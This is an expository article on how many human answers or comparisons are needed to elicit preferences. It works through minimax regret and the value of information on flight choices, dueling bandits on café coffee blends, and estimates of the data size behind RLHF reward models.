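Choosing the questions well reduces the error by a constant factor, but the error still shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of answers. Under the logistic choice model with a limited range of features, each answer gives at most a fixed amount of information about the weights, so ten times the precision always takes about 100 times as many answers. A binary search with correct answers would need only three or four more questions.

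Consistency may also be a poor measure of strength. Nearly everyone would choose the cheaper of two flights that differ only by a dollar in price. If 99 percent do, the logistic model puts the difference in utility at 4.6. It gives a difference of only 2.2 for two flights that people choose 90 to 10 because one saves them several hours. Yet hardly anyone would care much about losing the dollar. Gambles have a different weakness, since a cautious person may turn one down because they dislike risk, whatever their preferences about shirts.

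### Deciding before the utility is known

A good decision can take far less information than a good estimate. Blum and colleagues give an extreme case from auctions. A collector will pay $100 for a complete set of items but at most $50 if any item is missing, and a second bidder will pay at most $50 for the complete set. The auctioneer should give everything to the collector and does not need to know what either bidder would pay for the many smaller bundles.

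Susan's flights show how a few answers can settle a choice. She can book one of three:

- flight A costs $300, leaves during the day and has a stopover
- flight B costs $400, leaves at dawn and is direct
- flight C costs $550, leaves during the day and is direct

The robot knows only that she would pay between $0 and $400 to avoid a stopover and between $0 and $200 to avoid leaving at dawn. It measures utility in dollars. The *regret* of booking a flight is how much better off she would have been with her best alternative. For each flight, the robot works out the largest regret possible under any utility $u$ in the set $U$ that fits her answers so far. It then recommends the flight for which this figure is smallest, which is the *minimax regret*:

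$$\min_{x}\;\max_{u \in U}\;\max_{x'}\;\bigl[u(x') - u(x)\bigr].$$

Before any questions, flight C has the smallest worst-case regret, $250. The worst case is that Susan doesn't mind stopovers at all and should have taken flight A. The robot therefore asks whether she would pay $200 to avoid a stopover, and she says yes. Flight B now looks best. The robot asks whether she would pay $100 to avoid leaving at dawn, and she says no.

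| Flight | Worst-case regret at the start | After the first answer | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $300, daytime, stopover | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| B: $400, dawn, direct | $300 | $100 | $0 |
| C: $550, daytime, direct | $250 | $150 | $150 |

Two answers have settled the decision, because flight B is at least as good as the others under every utility that remains possible. Her utility is still uncertain, since avoiding a stopover could be worth $200 to $400 to her and sleeping in could be worth up to $100. Narrowing both ranges to at most 1 percent of their original widths would take 14 answers and wouldn't change the booking.

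If she had said yes to the second question, the robot would have recommended flight C, with a worst-case regret of $50. It could then stop if that regret was low enough, or ask another question.

### What is another question worth?

Minimax regret treats every possible utility alike, however unlikely. If the robot has probabilities for them, it can instead compute the *expected value of information*. This is how much better it expects its decision to be after hearing the answer to a question $q$:

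$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{a} P(a)\,\max_{x} E[u(x) \mid a] \;-\; \max_{x} E[u(x)],$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers.

Suppose all amounts within Susan's two ranges are equally likely. Before she answers any questions, flights A and B both cost her $500 on average, counting the inconvenience, and flight C costs $550. If she would pay more than $200 to avoid a stopover, flight B is the best choice at $500. If not, the average cost of flight A falls to $400. The expected cost after hearing her answer is $450, so the question is worth $50. Asking whether she would pay $100 to avoid dawn is worth only $25.

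After she says yes to the first question, the two approaches diverge. The best remaining question is whether she would pay $150 to avoid leaving at dawn, and asking it is worth only $6.25. If the time and patience needed to answer are worth more than that to her, the robot should book flight B immediately. The worst-case regret is still $100, so a robot designed to guarantee a low regret would keep asking.

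Boutilier and colleagues defend the guarantee because reliable probabilities for people's utilities are hard to get, and because a decision that is good on average does not help someone for whom it turns out badly. Critics can reply that the worst cases are often unlikely and that ruling them out wastes questions.

Looking only one question ahead can also mislead, because two questions may each be worth nothing alone yet change the decision together. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the whole interview as one sequential decision problem, in which each question carries a penalty and the learner plans several moves ahead. The best plan is usually too hard to compute, so most systems look only one question ahead.

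### How many questions the experiments took

Boutilier and colleagues tested minimax regret on simulated customers renting a car. The cars had 26 attributes, which allowed about 62 billion combinations. If any of these could be the best, finding it would take at least 36 yes-or-no answers. Before any questions, the worst-case regret was about 18 percent of the best achievable utility. It was below 2 percent on average after 80 questions and almost zero after 160. In a second test, with 48 million possible houses, worst-case regret fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions.

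These figures come from a strategy that asks about the most uncertain number affecting either the currently recommended option or the alternative that causes its worst-case regret. Susan's two flight questions followed the same rule. Another strategy always halves the widest range. With $n$ numbers to learn, it halves the bound on regret at least once every $n$ questions. That is a better guarantee, but the strategy did much worse in the tests, where many of its questions were about cars or houses that didn't exist.

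Braziunas and Boutilier used a GAI utility with 378 numbers for a similar car-rental problem and asked mostly about small groups of attributes. Fewer than 40 questions cut the worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05. This worked with gambles over a single group but not with plain local comparisons alone, which were very effective for about ten questions and then fell behind. Only the strategies that also asked about complete cars reduced the regret to zero. In their other study, they selected questions by expected value of information. After 50 questions, the loss from choosing the wrong car had fallen by at least half, whereas 100 random questions cut it by at most 20 percent. The estimated value of the next question typically reached zero after 20 to 30 questions, and the researchers continued with random questions from there. This fits the warning about looking only one step ahead.

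Chajewska and colleagues needed far fewer questions. Their program advises pregnant women on whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities, which of two tests to have, and what to do after the result. There are 108 possible outcomes. A previous study had recorded the utilities of 51 women, and they used four fifths of these to estimate how utilities vary and the rest to simulate new patients. The program stopped asking questions when the expected loss fell below a threshold.

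| Threshold | Average questions | Most questions | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 16 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 16 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover women of different ages, and losses are on a scale from 0 to 1. Two or three questions were often enough because only a few decisions were possible and the other women's utilities gave the program a good first guess. But the largest loss under the looser threshold was 0.28, the kind of outcome Boutilier and colleagues object to. Under the stricter threshold, the program asked more than twice as many questions, and the largest loss dropped by about two thirds.

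In all these experiments, the simulated people answered without error. A wrong answer can make the guarantee worthless. Suppose Susan would pay $180 to avoid leaving at dawn but mistakenly says she wouldn't pay $100. The robot then books flight B and calculates a worst-case regret of zero, although flight C would have left her $30 better off.

### Cutting down the set of possible utilities

Market researchers face a similar problem in *conjoint analysis*, a type of survey that estimates how much a customer values each feature of a product. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and colleagues treat each possible list of weights as a point in space. The weights that fit a respondent's answers form a region with flat sides, a *polyhedron*, and each new answer cuts part of it away. The method picks questions that shrink the region as fast as possible and uses a central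 point of the region as its estimate. It can therefore give an estimate even with fewer answers than weights, a case the $\sqrt{d/m}$ formula doesn't cover.

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, extends this to questions in which people choose the product they like best. They applied it to the design of executive education programmes, and 354 people on the web chose among four programmes at a time. Choosing one of four options can give up to two bits of information, twice as much as choosing between two, but the respondent has to read twice as many descriptions.

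A wrong choice removes the region that contains the true weights, so later questions search the wrong part. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, acknowledge that errors spread this way and propose a version that allows for errors and can also use prior information about the weights. The change resembles moving from ordinary binary search to a search that keeps every price as a candidate and only adjusts how much weight each one gets.

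Boutilier and colleagues also object that shrinking the whole region efficiently is the right aim for a researcher who wants to know what customers value, but not for someone choosing a car, because much of the effort goes into weights that affect only cars that aren't available to rent.

### When few answers are enough, and when they aren't

Few answers are enough when the unknown part of a utility is a single number. In 2026, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues studied how people and AI systems weigh the welfare of a group. They assume that the group's welfare is a *power mean* of its members' utilities,

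$$\left(\frac{u_1^p + \dots + u_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average and lower values of $p$ give more weight to those who are worse off.

Suppose two people can either have 4 each, or one can have 2 and the other 8. The ordinary average favours the unequal split, 5 to 4. At $p = -1$ the unequal split is worth 3.2, so the equal one wins. The two tie as $p$ approaches zero, so a person's choice between them shows whether their $p$ is above or below zero. Comparisons that tie at other values of $p$ narrow the range further. Becquey and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the search space. In tests with large language models, the method converged quickly and revealed differences between the models' social preferences.

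At the other extreme, even one good decision can take an enormous number of questions. Blum and colleagues describe an auction of 400 items in a 20-by-20 grid. One bidder is happy with any complete row and the other with any complete column, so the auctioneer can't satisfy both that way. But each bidder would also accept one other bundle. A coin toss assigns each item to one of these two bundles, so they don't overlap and together contain every item.

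Each bidder's preferences fit in a list of 21 bundles, and handing out the two extra bundles would satisfy both bidders. To find those two, the auctioneer has to ask about a bundle that contains no complete row or column, and any such question has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a yes. Finding the right division takes more than 500,000 questions on average, even if the auctioneer knows everything about the bidders except the results of the coin flips.

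## How many noisy comparisons does it take to find the best option?

When there are only a few options, a learner can compare them directly and ignore their attributes. Suppose a café wants to know which of ten coffee blends its customers like best. Each customer tastes two blends and says which one they prefer, and the café's software then picks two blends for the next customer. Tastes and moods vary, so a single answer is weak evidence of which blend customers prefer overall. Computer scientists call this a *dueling bandit* problem, after the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

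The *preference matrix* lists the probability $p_{ij}$ that option $i$ beats option $j$, for every pair of options. The *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The *gap* between two options is how far $p_{ij}$ is from one half, so if one blend beats another 60 percent of the time, their gap is 0.1. The blends other than the Condorcet winner can beat one another in a circle, so they don't have to form a ranking. The logistic choice model rules out such circles.

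### Nine matches

Suppose the winner beats each of its nine rivals 60 percent of the time. The café can play two blends against each other for $m$ comparisons, keep the one that most customers prefer, and bring in the next challenger. After nine matches, one blend is left. The winner plays in at most nine of them, so to find it with 95 percent confidence, its chance of losing any one match must be at most 0.05/9. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the cost of a majority vote, requires

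$$e^{-2m(0.1)^2} \leq \frac{0.05}{9}.$$

The smallest such $m$ is 260, for a total of 2,340 comparisons. Susan would need more than six years to make them alone, comparing two cups every morning.

A comparison between two options that aren't the best can give the wrong result without doing harm, because the best option would beat either of them. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses this fact to find the best option without assuming that the other options form a ranking.

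No method can do very much better. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, give a lower bound on the average number of comparisons. If $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the rival that beats it most clearly, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i} \frac{\ln(1/4\delta)}{\Delta_i^2},$$

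where the sum covers every option except the winner. The last column of the table applies it to the ten blends, assuming that no rival beats another more clearly than the winner does.

| Winner beats each rival | Comparisons per match | Nine matches | Lower bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 25,965 | 233,685 | 36,213 |
| 55% | 1,039 | 9,351 | 1,449 |
| 60% | 260 | 2,340 | 363 |
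| 70% | 65 | 585 | 91 |

As with majority votes, halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Adding options has a milder effect, since each new option adds one match and makes the other matches slightly longer.

The café can get much closer to the lower bound by ending a match as soon as one blend is 13 wins ahead, without raising the winner's risk. A match then takes 64 comparisons on average if it involves the winner and 169 if it is between two equally popular rivals. The total averages between about 580 and 1,420 comparisons, depending on the order of play.

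With many options, a knockout tournament takes fewer comparisons than a sequence of challengers, because the winner has to win only a few rounds. Wang and Ding's version allows each match in round $r$ an error risk of $6\delta/(\pi^2r^2)$. Over all rounds, the winner's risks add up to at most $\delta$. The first round contains half of all the matches, and its matches are the shortest. For 1,000 blends and a winner that beats each rival 60 percent of the time, a sequence of challengers would take about 495,500 comparisons and this tournament about 225,000.

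All these figures assume that the café knows the winner's gap is at least 0.1. If it doesn't, it has to continue each match until the result is clear, which can take a very long time when two losing blends are nearly tied. With Wang and Ding's stopping rule, two losing blends that split customers 50.5 to 49.5 would typically need about 650,000 comparisons. In their simulations, each halving of the smallest gap between any two options multiplied the average number of comparisons by about 4.6, even though the winner's gap stayed at 0.30. If the café knows a lower limit on the winner's gap, it can avoid this problem by capping every match. For a gap of 0.1, Wang and Ding's cap is 329 comparisons.

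### The cost of serving worse coffee

So far only the final choice has counted. But customers drink the coffee they are testing, so the café may also care how much bad coffee it serves during the test. Search companies have the same concern when they test ranking methods on people doing real searches.

*Cumulative regret* measures this cost. If option 1 is the winner and the café compares $i_t$ with $j_t$ in round $t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

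$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\Delta_{1,i_t} + \Delta_{1,j_t}}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{1,i}$ is the winner's gap over option $i$. (Minimax regret is a different quantity, which bounds the loss from a single decision.) In the example, comparing two rivals adds 0.1, comparing the winner with a rival adds 0.05, and serving the winner in both cups adds nothing. That last comparison also provides no information, so an algorithm has to decide when to stop learning.

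Suppose the café expects a million customers. The nine matches of 260 comparisons add at most 234 to its regret. But there is up to a 5 percent chance that the café picks the wrong blend, which would add 0.1 regret per customer, so this risk adds at most 5,000 to the expected regret. The café does better with longer matches. With 801 comparisons each, the risk of a wrong choice drops to one in a million and the expected regret is at most about 721. In general, keeping the risk near $1/T$ makes the regret from the matches grow with $\ln T$.

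A milder measure, *weak regret*, counts a round only if neither option is the winner. It suits a café where customers can leave the cup they like less. An algorithm can keep its current favourite in one cup and test challengers in the other, and this adds no weak regret if the favourite is the winner. Wang and Ding prove that the expected weak regret of their version stays finite even if it runs forever, and that for a fixed smallest gap the total is proportional to the number of options.

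### One algorithm, step by step

Setting the length of the matches requires knowing roughly how many customers will come. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, present an algorithm, RUCB, that doesn't need this number. It records $w_{ij}$, the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, and does the following in each round $t$:

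1. For every pair, it computes an optimistic estimate of how often $i$ beats $j$. This is the observed share of wins plus a bonus for uncertainty:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}}.$$

2. It picks a champion at random from the options whose optimistic estimate is at least one half against every rival. If there are none, it picks any option at random.
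3. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion. The champion counts as its own rival, with an estimate of exactly one half.
4. It compares the two and records the result.

Suppose that after 1,000 customers, blend A has beaten blend B in 60 of 100 comparisons. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the bonus is 0.19, so B's optimistic estimate against A is 0.59 and B may still be the winner. If A had won 240 of 400, the bonus would be 0.09 and B's estimate would be 0.494. B would no longer be a possible champion, and if A were the champion, the algorithm would rank serving A in both cups above comparing A with B.

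B isn't ruled out permanently, because the bonus grows slowly with $t$. If the café made no more comparisons between A and B, B's estimate would climb back to one half at about the 2,550th customer. By the millionth customer, ruling out a blend that loses 60 to 40 takes about 705 comparisons with the winner. The regret keeps growing because of these occasional checks, but only logarithmically.

Zoghi and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, no pair other than the winner with itself comes up more than $\max\{C, D\ln t\}$ times. For the ten blends with $\alpha = 1$ and 95 percent confidence, $C$ is 6,000 and $D$ is at most 400. But their experiments used $\alpha = 0.51$, which makes $C$ larger than $10^{250}$, so the bound is useless for the setting they tested.

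The evidence for that setting comes from simulations. Zoghi and colleagues built preference matrices for up to 64 search-ranking methods from real search data and a model of how users click. RUCB ended with one-fifth to one-tenth the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, an earlier algorithm that compares random pairs and drops clear losers. It also reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time.

### How low can the regret go?

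The bound for RUCB adds up the costs of all pairs, so it grows with the square of the number of options $K$. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, show that growth proportional to $K\ln T$ is possible and work out the exact constant. Their lower bound starts from the evidence needed to rule out one option. Each comparison that $i$ makes with a rival $j$ that beats it contributes, on average,

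$$d(p_{ij}, \tfrac12) = p_{ij}\ln(2p_{ij}) + (1-p_{ij})\ln\bigl(2(1-p_{ij})\bigr).$$

For large $T$, any algorithm that does well on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner must collect about $\ln T$ of evidence against each losing option. Each comparison with a blend that loses 60 to 40 contributes 0.0201, so with a million customers the café needs about 686 comparisons to rule that blend out, close to RUCB's 705. If no rival is clearly better than another, the total regret for all nine rivals is at least about 309, compared with 721 for the nine long matches.

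Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm, RMED, tracks this evidence for each option and keeps testing an option while its total is within roughly $\ln t$ of the smallest. One version provably matches the lower bound, including the constant. On a dataset of 5,000 Japanese users' preferences among 16 kinds of sushi, and on all but one of the other datasets, the simplest version of RMED had less than half the regret of RUCB.

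The exception was an artificial case that shows why the winner isn't always the best opponent for ruling out a rival. The winner beats each of three rivals 60 percent of the time, while the rivals form a circle in which each beats the next 90 percent of the time. With a million rounds, it takes about 686 comparisons with the winner to rule out a rival, but only about 38 with the rival that beats it 90 percent of the time. Each of those 38 comparisons causes twice as much regret, since neither option is the winner, but the total regret is still about one-ninth as large.

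The learner first has to find such an opponent, and with many options this search can take most of the comparisons. Saad and colleagues describe a trade-off between finding an informative comparison and repeating it often enough to be sure. If $s$ of the $K$ options beat option $i$ with a gap of at least $\Delta$, it takes on the order of $K/(s\Delta^2)$ comparisons to find one of them and $\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ to confirm the result.

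Suppose there are 1,000 options, the winner beats each of the others only 51 percent of the time, and each of the others has 100 rivals that beat it 90 percent of the time. Ruling out the others by comparing each one with the winner would take about 30 million comparisons for 95 percent confidence. Ruling them out by comparing each one with the rivals that usually beat it would take about 80,000. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large. In simulations with up to 900 options, the number of comparisons the new algorithm needed grew more slowly than it did for two earlier algorithms. With 64 options, one of the earlier algorithms was sometimes competitive.

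These results assume that the preference matrix never changes. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) presents an algorithm that also works when the matrix changes. With a fixed matrix, its regret grows as the sum of $\ln T/\Delta_{1,i}$ over the losing options. If preferences shift in the worst possible way, its regret grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, which is about 3,200 for ten blends and a million customers, ignoring constant factors.

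### When the best option depends on the context

The best coffee may depend on what the customer is eating. If the café serves 100 dishes and learns about each one separately, it needs nine matches per dish. That is 900 matches and 234,000 comparisons in total, and each dish still has up to a 5 percent chance of getting the wrong blend.

A *contextual dueling bandit* shares information between contexts. Suppose four numbers describe each coffee, such as its acidity and bitterness, and five describe each dish, such as its sweetness and fat content. Multiplying each coffee number by each dish number gives $d = 20$ features, and the utility of a coffee with a dish is a weighted sum of them. The products make the preference conditional, because bitterness can raise the utility with a sweet dish and lower it with a salty one. The café has to learn only 20 weights, and each customer's answer helps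 it learn preferences for every dish.

The error formula for numerical utilities suggests that, for the same accuracy, learning $d$ weights from varied comparisons takes roughly $d$ times as many answers as one match, which measures a single difference in utility. Twenty features therefore take about as many comparisons as 20 matches, or 5,200 instead of 234,000.

The saving depends entirely on whether the features capture what matters to customers. If customers want a milky coffee with one particular pastry for a reason that none of the five dish numbers captures, the café can't learn that preference by collecting more data. It could give every dish its own set of weights, but it would then have to learn nine numbers for each dish, 900 in total, and would lose the saving.

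Saha, in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, analyses this problem under the logistic choice model and gives two algorithms. In each round, the simpler one estimates the weights from all the answers so far, discards the options that are clearly worse than another, and compares the two remaining options whose difference in utility is most uncertain. Its regret, now measured in utility, is at most on the order of $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The other improves this to $\sqrt{dT}$, and Saha proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

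For 20 features and a million customers, $\sqrt{dT}$ is about 4,500, or 0.0045 per customer, ignoring constant factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dishes, and it depends on the number of blends only through a logarithm. The bound grows with $\sqrt{T}$ rather than $\ln T$ because it has to hold however small the gap between the best options is.

Offering customers more than two blends at once doesn't improve this rate if they name only their favourite. Saha proves the same lower bound for choices from sets of any size.

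Counting regret only for the better of the two options, known as weak regret, doesn't help either. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) prove in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* that weak regret has a lower bound of the same order, $\sqrt{dT}$, when each option's feature vector has length at most 1, and $d\sqrt{T}$ when every feature can range from −1 to 1. Without contexts, an algorithm can settle on one winner and stop incurring weak regret, but here the best option can change with each new context.

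Bengs and colleagues also introduce CoLSTIM, an algorithm that adds random noise to its estimated utilities, more where it is less certain, and picks the option with the highest total. It then picks the strongest competitor to that option, raising its estimates for options it is less certain about. Its regret is at most on the order of $d\sqrt{T}$, or $\sqrt{dT}$ if the contexts are varied enough, again up to logarithmic factors.

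In simulations with 50 options and ten features, CoLSTIM had the lowest regret, even when it assumed the wrong kind of noise. Saha's simpler algorithm did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random. Methods that ignored the context did about as well as random choice, because the features changed in every round and no option stayed the best.

Later work relaxes the assumption that utility is a weighted sum of known features. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, allow any known class of functions, provided that it contains the true preference probabilities. Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, use a neural network to represent utilities. They bound the regret by

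$$d\sqrt{\sum_{t}\sigma_t^2} + \sqrt{dT},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the answer in round $t$. The first term shrinks when people answer consistently. However, the proof requires a network whose width grows at least as fast as $T^6$, which is $10^{18}$ for 1,000 comparisons. Earlier proofs required $T^{14}$. The method did well in tests with networks of practical size, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

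In other problems, people compare whole sequences of actions, such as two attempts by a robot to walk. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$ for this case. With $d = 20$ features, that is 20 times $\sqrt{dT}$, but the algorithm avoids a computationally infeasible search over possible behaviours. One version aims to keep regret low and another aims to end with a good policy, because low cumulative regret doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. A third version collects comparisons in batches, so people don't have to answer after every round.

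### What if no option beats all the others?

Suppose customers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60 percent of the time. A sequence of matches still produces a champion, but which blend wins depends on the order. If A meets B first, A probably wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B probably wins and then loses to A. The café won't detect the cycle unless it also compares the champion with the blends it has not yet met.

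In practice, a Condorcet winner often exists. Zoghi and colleagues examined subsets of their 64 ranking methods and found one in more than 97 percent of them, whatever the subset size. A complete ranking without cycles quickly became rare as the subsets grew.

When there is no such winner, the café has to decide what "best" means. A *Copeland winner* is an option that beats the most rivals. In the circle of three, each blend beats one rival, so all three are Copeland winners. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) shows that the lowest possible regret still grows with $\ln T$. The constant multiplying $\ln T$ depends on the set of comparisons that can prove, with the least regret, that some option is a Copeland winner.

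A *Borda winner* has the highest average win rate against the other options. At least one always exists, but it can differ from the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 percent of the time, and B beats C 90 percent of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because it averages 69.5 percent to A's 51 percent. Zoghi and colleagues argue for A, since users who have to choose between the two would prefer it. That argument is weaker if the café cares less about a 51 to 49 margin than about how well a blend does against the whole menu.

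Finding the Borda winner is simple, because the café can compare each blend with random opponents and average the results. Keeping regret low is harder, because accurate averages require comparisons with bad blends too, and each one adds regret. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a worst-case lower bound on regret of order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ when options have $d$ features. For 20 features and a million customers, that is about 74,000 before constants, compared with about 4,500 if the bound were of order $\sqrt{dT}$.

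## What do these bounds imply for the amount of data behind a reward model?

A language model can write far too many responses to a request for people to compare them all. Developers therefore train a reward model on a limited number of human comparisons and use its scores to judge the responses people haven't compared.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual method. Developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that outputs a single score. The rest of the network turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, and the score $r(x,y)$ is a weighted sum of them. For each comparison in which someone preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, training reduces the loss

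$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}.$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. If the features stay fixed, minimizing this loss is the same problem as learning a linear utility, where the error falls as $\sqrt{d/m}$. But developers usually train the whole network, so the features change too.

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N*. The language model writes $N$ responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring responses more often. It maximises

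$$E[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the responses of the trained model $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers include this penalty because the scores are only estimates, and a model that moves far enough may end up with responses that score well without being good.

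### How many comparisons developers use

In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained a reward model for text summaries on about 65,000 human comparisons. By 2023, Meta had collected more than a million for its Llama 2 models. Votes on public forums were a cheaper source of comparisons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a 2022 dataset of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but has a higher score.

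Datasets with careful human labels are still fairly small. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), and HelpSteer3 has a little over 40,000 comparisons. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is much larger, with over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries.

The largest datasets rely on votes or on other models. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 15 million pairs of answers from the forum site StackExchange. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators worked only on the first stage, which covered about a million pairs. Language models and reward models filtered the rest.

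Newer work doesn't always use more data. The reward model in *RightDiff* (November 2026) draws on a pool of about 109,000 pairs from public datasets, with 50,000 for the first stage of training and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. A large language model lists the differences between the two responses in each pair and judges which is better, and the developers discard the pair if this judgment contradicts the original label.

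### Does accuracy keep rising with more data?

More comparisons help only if their labels are good. In an early version of their dataset, Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs and saw no improvement over their initial reward model, but adding filtered pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8 percent of a 16-million-pair mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

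The benefit of human labels also depended on what information and tools the annotators had. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had notes on what the user was probably looking for, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. Labels from language models without human examples to guide them added only 0.1 points.

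The benefit of more data also depends on what the test measures. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on their forum votes. With more data, the loss fell steadily on tests with deliberately flawed responses. On questions with a verifiable answer, it fell mainly for the larger models. They found no trend on tests of subjective preference, and suggest this is because some of these tests favour a certain style, such as longer answers, while the scores their larger models give depend less on style.

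Disagreement between people also limits how low the loss can go. If 84 percent of people prefer the same response in every pair, no model can get the average loss below 0.44. If people are evenly divided, the minimum is 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

Still, training on forum votes first improved the results of training on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human comparisons. The gains were largest with few human comparisons, and exceeded 10 percent on some tests.

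### An estimate with 1,000 attributes

The CP-net results allow a rough estimate of how many comparisons conditional preferences might require. Suppose people's preferences between responses depend on 1,000 two-valued attributes, such as whether a response is short or includes an example, and each attribute has at most three parents. These numbers are purely illustrative. The formula that Alanazi and colleagues use for the largest CP-net gives

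$$(1000-3)\times 2^3 + 2^3 - 1 = 7{,}983$$

table rows. With membership queries alone, finding the parents takes on the order of $n2^k\log_2 n$ answers, or about 80,000 before constants.

The constants more than double this. The random-settings calculation that gave 68 settings for 20 attributes gives 158 for 1,000. Asking about every attribute under each setting takes 158,000 questions, and finding each of up to 2,994 arrows takes at most ten more, for a total of at most 187,940. At five seconds a question, one person would need about 33 eight-hour days.

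Human error multiplies the number of comparisons needed. If each reply independently has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, repeating each question until one answer leads by 11 takes about 18 replies on average.

| What the learner has to do | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Identify the CP-net from membership queries, no errors | up to 187,940 |
| The same, with 20% fresh errors | about 3.4 million |
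| Estimate a utility with 7,983 numbers and known groups of attributes, typical error 0.5 | at least 128,000 |

The last row uses the earlier result that such an estimate takes at least $16d$ answers under the logistic choice model. This bound already accounts for noise, but it assumes the learner knows which attributes interact.

These figures are similar in size to real datasets, but that is weak evidence for the assumptions, because almost any dataset could be matched by choosing a suitable number of parents. If each attribute had at most one parent, about 12,000 error-free answers would be enough. With up to ten parents, the CP-net could have more than a million rows, and the scaling term alone would be about 10 million.

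### Where the estimate doesn't fit

The estimate assumes that the learner starts with a list of attributes. A reward model has to learn its own, mostly from the text used to train the original language model. Liu and colleagues list feature vectors with 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and 12,288 for GPT-3. If 4,096 fixed features captured everything people care about, $16d$ would be about 66,000 comparisons. If those features missed something important, more comparisons would help only by changing them.

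Some useful features carry over between subjects. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that a model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board predicted 62.9 percent of people's choices between chatbot responses, while a model trained on votes from the whole site predicted 62.8 percent.

The CP-net algorithms also query swaps, which are hard to write in ordinary language because making a letter warmer usually changes its length and vocabulary as well. Swaps are easier to write for programs, and one of the sources for *RightDiff* introduces a bug into a program and removes comments that would reveal it. Such pairs work well when there is a right answer. For matters of taste, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that very similar responses can make labels noisy and expensive.

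Features may not vary independently in pairs of ordinary responses. If the more accurate response is nearly always the longer one, the comparisons can't separate accuracy from length, just as comparisons of flights couldn't separate price from time when the cheaper flight was always slower.

Another difference is that the answers come from many people. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per person and MultiPref about 184, far too few to identify one person's preferences in the 1,000-attribute example, so a reward model mostly has to learn what people have in common. Datasets for a single country are smaller. *PLURAL* (2026) has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil. It also extracts 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil from Community Alignment, using only prompts that participants wrote themselves.

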